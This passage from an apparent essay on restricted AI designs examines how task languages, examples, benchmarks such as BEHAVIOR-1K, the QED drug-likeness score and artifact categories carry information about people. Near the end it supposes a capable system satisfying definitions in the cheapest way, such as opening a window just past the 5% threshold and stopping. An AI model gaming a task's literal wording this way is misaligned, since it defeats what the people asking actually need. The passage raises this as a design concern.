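Chollet based the puzzles on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people acquire very early in life. It includes counting, simple geometry, and the ideas that objects hold together, that they continue to exist, and that things can act towards a goal. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the public training puzzles are meant to expose solvers to all the core knowledge they need. The Tiny Recursive Model can therefore pick up some human habits of perception from the puzzles.

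CompressARC doesn't train on those puzzles, but Liao and Gu used them as a guide when they designed its network by hand. The network has operations that shift things by one cell or carry a value along a line. It also treats a puzzle and its rotated, reflected or colour-swapped versions as equally likely. An ordinary image-processing network trained on the same data solved only 0.75% of the puzzles, while CompressARC solved 20%, so the design matters a lot. Liao and Gu also list a program that tried combinations of ready-made rules and solved 40% of a different set of puzzles without any training. Its programmers had to guess what kinds of rule a puzzle author would use.

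Knowledge of which patterns people notice is a human model in the broad sense, but a fairly harmless one. Some of this knowledge isn't specific to people. A system that learned only from machine parts would also need to represent solid objects that persist and push each other, though it would have less reason to learn that people find a symmetrical pattern more natural than an irregular one.

### What examples don't convey well

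Prohibitions are hard to show by example. Suppose an engineer gives a restricted AI 20 pumps, each with the bracket her workshop made for it. None of the brackets is welded to the wall. The AI can't tell whether she forbids welding or has never needed it. She could add a welded bracket and mark it as wrong, but the fault might be the weld, the steel or the shape. To isolate the weld, she would need two brackets that differ only in the weld. It's much easier to write "never weld it". The participants who surrounded their patterns with pebbles had a similar problem, because each pebble ruled out only what could have been in one cell.

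Priorities are also difficult to specify by example, because a single choice sets only a limit on how much one thing is worth relative to another. If the engineer chooses a 600-gram bracket with two wing bolts over a 400-gram one with eight screws, she shows that easy removal is worth at least 200 grams to her, but it could be worth 900. If the true figure is between 0 and 1,000 grams, five well-chosen comparisons could narrow it to a range of about 31 grams, but the answer may be different for a pump that nobody ever removes. Each comparison also gives the AI information about a person's preferences. Researchers use this method to teach AI systems human values, so a designer who relies on it is building a human model, even if it covers only brackets.

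Examples often omit rare cases. If one row in 1,000 has an unusual format, a user who picks ten rows at random has about a 1% chance of including one. Gulwani describes a forum user who wanted to extract phone numbers from product records. The expert's first program searched for a square bracket, but the second record had none. The next program searched for the first hyphen, and failed on a record with a hyphen in the name "GEDA-MARY". The third program worked. The user found these mistakes because all the records were already in the spreadsheet, whereas an engineer designing a bracket can't check every situation the part will meet in the next ten years.

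A rule can also fit every example by accident. One of Gulwani's colleagues wanted to count visits to web pages in a folder called "pictures". FlashFill got the right results, but its program checked whether each address contained six slashes, which happened to be true only of the pages in that folder. The program would have missed a page stored directly in the folder rather than in a subfolder, because its address would have had five slashes.

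Finally, people can only give an example if they know the right output. Anyone who understands a column of names can type a surname, but the engineer can't draw the lightest possible bracket, because finding it is the task. Examples of existing brackets might lead the AI to design another ordinary one. She could instead give it a test, such as a calculation of whether a design will hold the pump, but then she would be specifying the task with a formula. She could also approve the designs she likes, but then the AI would be learning what she approves of, which is the knowledge Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out.

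## Human purposes built into the words of a task language

People choose the words of a task language to get certain things done, so even a short, closed vocabulary contains some information about those people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant expected even abstract puzzles to carry such information, especially if someone had adapted them to encode a practical problem. If engineers disguised the design of a city's transit network as a puzzle about moving tokens around a graph, the tokens would still go into the centre every 24 hours and out again about nine hours later, reflecting the human working day.

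Like the wording of a request, a vocabulary can carry information about people that a particular AI system can't recover. A cook who reads "chicken leg: 74°C" knows that this temperature makes the meat safe to eat. A system with information only about heat can infer that somebody wants chicken legs at 74°C, but not why. Almost any useful vocabulary carries some such information, so the risk depends mostly on how much of it the system can recover.

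### Household robotics

*BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,000 simulated household activities for testing robots. To choose them, the researchers asked 1,461 people in the US to rate, from 1 to 10, how much they wanted a robot to do various activities for them. Scrubbing the bathroom floor scored near the top and playing games near the bottom. The researchers kept the 909 highest-scoring activities of the 2,090 surveyed and added 91 from an earlier benchmark, so the list largely reflects what these people would rather not do themselves.

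The researchers had already removed activities that involve other people or live animals, such as asking for a raise, because the simulator couldn't handle them. Removing them also keeps out much of the social knowledge that would worry the designers of a restricted AI.

People without technical training used predicates, which are conditions the simulator can test, to write a formal goal for each activity. Some predicates depend much more on human judgement than others.

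| Predicate | What the simulator tests | What people had to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On top of | One object is directly above another and touches it | Very little |
| Frozen | The temperature is at or below a threshold, normally 0°C | Very little |
| Filled | Liquid takes up more than half the container | How full is full enough |
| Cooked | The food has reached its cooking temperature and never its burning temperature | The right temperature for each food |
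| Open | A relevant joint has moved more than 5% of its range | Which moving parts count |

To decide which objects could be open at all, annotators considered whether each was "designed to be opened", which is a question about the maker's purpose. Someone also had to mark on each object model which parts count towards "open", such as a microwave's door but not its buttons. GPT-3 supplied the answers for eight properties, including whether a person could easily slice the object with a knife, so a language model trained on human text helped to write the vocabulary. A robot can use the finished labels without the language model.

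Li and colleagues point out that in the previous version of the benchmark, opening a window by a crack could change it from "not open" to "open", although people wouldn't normally call it open. They introduced pairs such as "filled" and "empty", with a gap between the two. When an annotator writes "not filled", the software now substitutes "empty", because people tend to leave out details that seem like common sense. Grice described pragmatic inferences of this kind, but here the designers made the inference once and built it into the word.

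A robot could learn from the 1,000 goals that people usually want stains removed and chicken heated above 74°C. It could then roughly predict what they will ask for next, so it would have a human model in the broad sense. But the goals contain nothing about germs, guests or embarrassment. "Cooked" is a label for a temperature test, much as "customer" is a bare label in Attempto.

### A chemical score with patients and chemists in it

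Drug designers use words that look much less human. They often call a molecule "drug-like" if it has the physical and chemical properties of a typical medicine. In *Quantifying the chemical beauty of drugs*, Bickerton, Paolini and colleagues (2012) turned this idea into a score from 0 to 1 that a program can calculate from eight properties of a molecule, including its mass, how readily it dissolves in fat and how many of its bonds can rotate.

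The researchers collected 771 approved drugs that people take by mouth and plotted how often each value of each property occurred. They fitted a curve to each plot, so that a common value scores close to 1 and a rare one close to 0. In the simplest version, the overall score is the geometric mean of these eight desirabilities, *d*₁ to *d*₈:

QED = exp[(ln *d*₁ + ln *d*₂ + … + ln *d*₈) / 8].

If seven properties score 0.9 and the eighth scores 0.1, the result is about 0.68. An ordinary average would be 0.8, so the formula penalizes a molecule more for one bad property.

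The curves contain information about people, even though all eight inputs describe the molecule. The 771 drugs had to get through the human gut, pass clinical trials and seem worth selling. They also had to be taken by mouth, and *Current Trends and Challenges in Drug-Likeness Prediction* mentions convenience and compliance (whether patients take a medicine as directed) as reasons for designing oral drugs. Bickerton and colleagues note that researchers could refit the curves for another species, which might absorb different molecules.

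One input is a count of "structural alerts", which are fragments that chemists have learned to distrust. In the weighted version that the researchers preferred, this count has the largest of the eight weights. They chose the weights using a mathematical measure of information to avoid subjective choices, but the list of fragments still reflects chemists' judgement.

The score also partly predicts which compounds chemists like. In a survey at the drug company AstraZeneca, 79 chemists considered 17,117 compounds and said whether they would work on each one if it showed promise. The average score was 0.67 for the compounds they found attractive and 0.49 for the others. The scores of the two groups overlapped a lot, so the score is only a rough guide to any chemist's opinion.

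This matters for Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits. *Optimizing interactions to protein binding sites by integrating docking-scoring strategies* describes a generative AI system that, in some runs, optimized the average of this score and a protein-binding score. Such a system is partly searching for molecules that chemists will like the look of, even if it contains no description of a chemist. If chemists then review its designs by eye, their approval is weaker evidence than it seems. But the system can't adapt its designs to a particular reviewer, because the eight curves don't change.

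### Physics

Human purposes are hardest to find in words such as "mass", "charge" and "distance". A physicist from another planet would probably need similar concepts, because they help predict how things move, regardless of who is observing. The size of a kilogram is a historical accident, but knowing it reveals very little about people.

Some units contain information about humans. Engineers measure a lamp's power in watts and its brightness in lumens, and the lumen weights each colour of light by how sensitive the human eye is to it. A system that designs lamps to give the most lumens per watt is therefore using a description of human eyesight, although that description appears in its equations as an ordinary number.

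Most of the human information in physics is in the choice of problems. Suppose an AI receives 10,000 mechanics problems. Nearly every falling object in them accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, the air is usually at about 20°C, and many of the beams have to support moving loads of around 75 kg. The AI could infer that the people setting the problems live under that gravity and care about something that weighs about 75 kg and moves around on beams. Each request carries a limited amount of information, but it adds up over thousands of requests. Designers could make the pattern harder to see by mixing in invented problems with random values. Even without this precaution, the AI would learn about human bodies and buildings, but hardly anything about what people believe.

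### What makes something a chair or a boat

Mass has a definition that a machine can apply, but words for artifacts, the things people make, are much harder to define physically. Chairs, for example, come in many shapes and materials. Defining a chair by its function, as something for sitting on, seems more promising.

Malt and Johnson (1989), in *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, tested this idea with 12 kinds of artifact. In the first experiment, 40 people read descriptions of objects that had the usual function but an unusual appearance. One object provided extra warmth when worn over a shirt, but was made of rubber and had buckles across the back and sleeves ending in gloves. Participants rated whether it was a sweater, from 1 ("definitely is not") to 7 ("definitely is"). The unusual objects averaged 4.35, compared with 6.58 for ordinary ones. Five of the 12 scored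 below the midpoint of 4, so having the usual function wasn't enough.

The second experiment kept the normal appearance and changed the function. For example, one object was wedge-shaped, with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides, but it collected marine samples automatically and people were never allowed on board. Seven of the 12 objects still scored above the midpoint, even though their descriptions ruled out the usual function. However, the average was only 4.14, and 4 meant "can't decide", so people seem to have been more unsure about these objects than convinced that they belonged.

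Malt and Johnson argue that defining each function more broadly would make the problem worse, in reply to the objection that their definitions were too narrow. If a boat is anything that carries things over water, the sampling vessel qualifies, but so do rafts and life preservers.

The psychologist Paul Bloom proposed that the maker's intention determines what kind of thing an object is. As Hampton et al. summarise this view, an object may be a chair because its designer meant it to serve as one. This explains why a broken chair is still a chair. It also fits an earlier experiment by Lance Rips, in which people tended to call an umbrella-shaped object a lampshade if somebody had made it to be one. Hampton et al. add that people don't ignore appearance, even though there is strong evidence that deeper causes such as the maker's intention matter.

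If Bloom is even partly right, no measurement of an object can completely settle what it is. Two identical wooden cubes could be a stool and a sculpture. To tell them apart, a system would need information about what their makers intended, and a restricted AI isn't supposed to have much of that.

### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a related difficulty with rules. A rule that forbids vehicles in a park clearly applies to an ordinary car, but it's less clear whether it applies to a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general words "open texture", and argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that rule-makers can't avoid it because they can't foresee every case.

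Open texture differs slightly from vagueness. Everybody already knows that "tall" has borderline cases, whereas "vehicle" might seem perfectly clear until somebody invents a delivery robot. Hart also thought that the rule-makers' aims are incomplete. Until they consider the toy car, they haven't decided how much quiet to give up for the children's pleasure, so even a perfect model of what they wanted when they wrote the rule might contain no answer.

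The designers of a restricted AI can replace "vehicle" with "anything with a motor and a mass above 50 kg". This definition settles whether the rule covers a toy car and most delivery robots, but it also keeps out an ambulance and some electric wheelchairs. The system would apply the rule consistently without understanding people, so someone would have to notice when the result was absurd.

### Would any learner find the same categories?

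One objection is that these examples exaggerate how human our categories are. Birds share feathers, beaks and ancestors, so any system that studied animals might group them together. *Objects, Parts, and Categories* (Tversky and Hemenway, 1984) discusses evidence that some levels of description are more useful than others. For instance, "table" is more informative than "furniture" or "card table", and this middle level stands out in measures of perception, behaviour and communication. If categories at this level best sum up the world, a restricted AI could discover them without learning anything about us.

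This argument is reasonable for animals and chemical elements but weaker for artifacts. Malt and Johnson note that people consider a penguin a full member of the bird category but a lamp only marginally a piece of furniture. People are also more willing to say "you can call it whichever you want" about an artifact that is hard to classify. Several measures agree on the level of "table", but they all come from people, so they can't show that a very different learner would choose that level too.

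*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* uses the word "tree" to illustrate a problem with learning concepts from people. A good enough fake can fool whatever method people use to decide whether something is a tree. A system trained to predict people would learn that method, including its mistakes, and the method may differ from any concept of what is really a tree. The post raises the hope that some abstractions are universal enough for an AI to have them anyway, but it predicts that a system's concepts will move further from ours as the system becomes more capable.

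If a restricted AI used categories different from ours, the trouble would mainly be in communication. It might divide plants by how they transport water, which would be excellent for botany. But if an engineer asked it to avoid damaging the trees, someone would have to translate "trees" into its categories and check that the translation included the shrubs she cared about and excluded the plastic palm in the lobby.

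The world also contains human categories because people have rearranged it. A robot that measured thousands of homes would find many flat surfaces about 75 cm above the floor, often with chairs around them. It could discover a category close to "table" without language, but it would have learned this from human habits.

### Working out what people want from how they left a room

Rohin Shah, who later debated human models with Garrabrant, worked on extracting such information deliberately. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine a woman called Alice asking a household robot to go to a purple door. A vase is in the way, and she forgets to tell the robot not to break it. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which suggests she has been avoiding it.

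Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times without breaking the vase. Someone indifferent to the vase would break it on 30% of trips, and someone who cared would break it on 1%. The vase would survive all five trips about 17% of the time if she were indifferent and 95% of the time if she cared. If the robot initially considered both equally likely, it should now be about 85% sure that Alice cares.

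The researchers' method does this for whole histories. It describes what Alice wants by a list of weights, θ, with one weight for each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases. The probability of the room's present state, *s*₀, is

p(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ),

where the sum covers every possible history τ that ends in *s*₀. The method looks for the weights that make this probability highest, then adds them to the goal that Alice stated.

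The robot avoided the vase in a simple simulated room. In another test it had no stated goal, but it observed two apples in a basket that had started empty, and began to pick more. In a third, one of two batteries was missing and a toy train was still running. The robot correctly inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she disliked having batteries, because the evidence couldn't distinguish the two preferences.

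To do any of this, the robot needed a good deal of information in advance:

- It assumed that Alice usually chooses actions that serve her goals, and makes mistakes mostly when little depends on the choice.
- It knew how the room works, including what would have happened without her.
- It had a list of features that the researchers had written by hand.
- It had an estimate of how long she had been acting.

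If the robot wrongly assumed that Alice had spent 100 steps collecting two apples, it also wrongly concluded that she couldn't want apples much. When it had information that her route had never passed near a vase, it couldn't infer whether she valued the vase, and broke it. Shah and colleagues also note that the method wouldn't discover that people want oxygen in the air, because people didn't put it there.

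The list of features matters most for vocabulary, because a feature such as "number of broken vases" already describes the room in human terms. A robot that recorded only the positions of bits of china would have much less reason to distinguish a vase from its fragments. The robot used a small model of Alice and a list of things she might care about to recover information about her from the room.

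*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later removed some of this help by replacing the handwritten features with learned ones. It also trained a model to work backwards from the present. The method could reproduce a skill in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, from a single state. But that state came from an agent already performing the skill as well as possible, so it was much better evidence than an ordinary untidy room.

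*RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) reports evidence that agents learn about human preferences on their own only if their environment contains real or simulated people. This is encouraging for restricted AI because designers can leave people out of a simulation more easily than objects such as furniture. It's less reassuring for a very capable system, which might come up with the idea of Alice by itself. Apples don't normally collect in baskets, so a system that tried hard enough to explain why these had might conclude that something wanted them there.

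### Replacing "table" with a measurement

A designer could try to remove human purposes by replacing each word with a physical test. For example, a "table" might be any rigid, level surface of at least 0.3 square metres, between 65 and 80 cm above the floor.

| Object | Passes the test? | Would people call it a table? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dining table, 75 cm high | Yes | Yes |
| Coffee table, 45 cm high | No | Yes |
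| Bar table, 105 cm high | No | Yes |
| Drawing table with a sloping top | No | Yes |
| Dining table upside down in a van | No | Yes |
| Chest of drawers, 75 cm high | Yes | No |
| Deep windowsill, 70 cm high | Yes | No |
| Packing crate, 70 cm high, with lunch on it | Yes | Perhaps, for now |

Widening the range to 40–110 cm would include the coffee table and the bar table, but also washing machines, kitchen worktops and the top of a hot stove.

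The advantage is that an inspector can check every decision with a tape measure and a spirit level, and the system needs no information about anyone's intentions. The range of 65 to 80 cm still contains human information, since it suits seated adults, but those two numbers are as harmless as the table of comfortable room temperatures.

The drug-likeness score has similar strengths and weaknesses. It replaces a chemist's impression with eight measurements that anybody can repeat. But good drugs can fail tests of this kind. Atorvastatin, the cholesterol medicine sold as Lipitor, breaks more than one limit in the rule of five, an older and simpler set of limits, and Bickerton and colleagues found that 6% of oral drugs do the same. A molecule can also have properties typical of drugs without treating any disease.

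These errors matter more if the system is better at searching, as with the request for the lightest bracket. A simple robot that has to put a cup on a "table" will probably go to the dining table, because most of the surfaces that pass the test are tables. A system that looks for the easiest way to satisfy every definition is more likely to put the cup on the windowsill. If someone asks it to open a window to let out smoke, it may move the window just over 5% of its range and stop.

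Designers can reduce the errors by fitting the measurement to the task instead of to the word "table". A cup can go on any level surface that can hold a kilogram and isn't hot, including the windowsill. Laying a table for six people requires enough space, legroom and somewhere to sit. Clearing the table after dinner requires finding the one where people ate, whatever its height. The designers would have to go through each command that contains "table" and decide what it needs, which takes somebody who knows what people do at tables.
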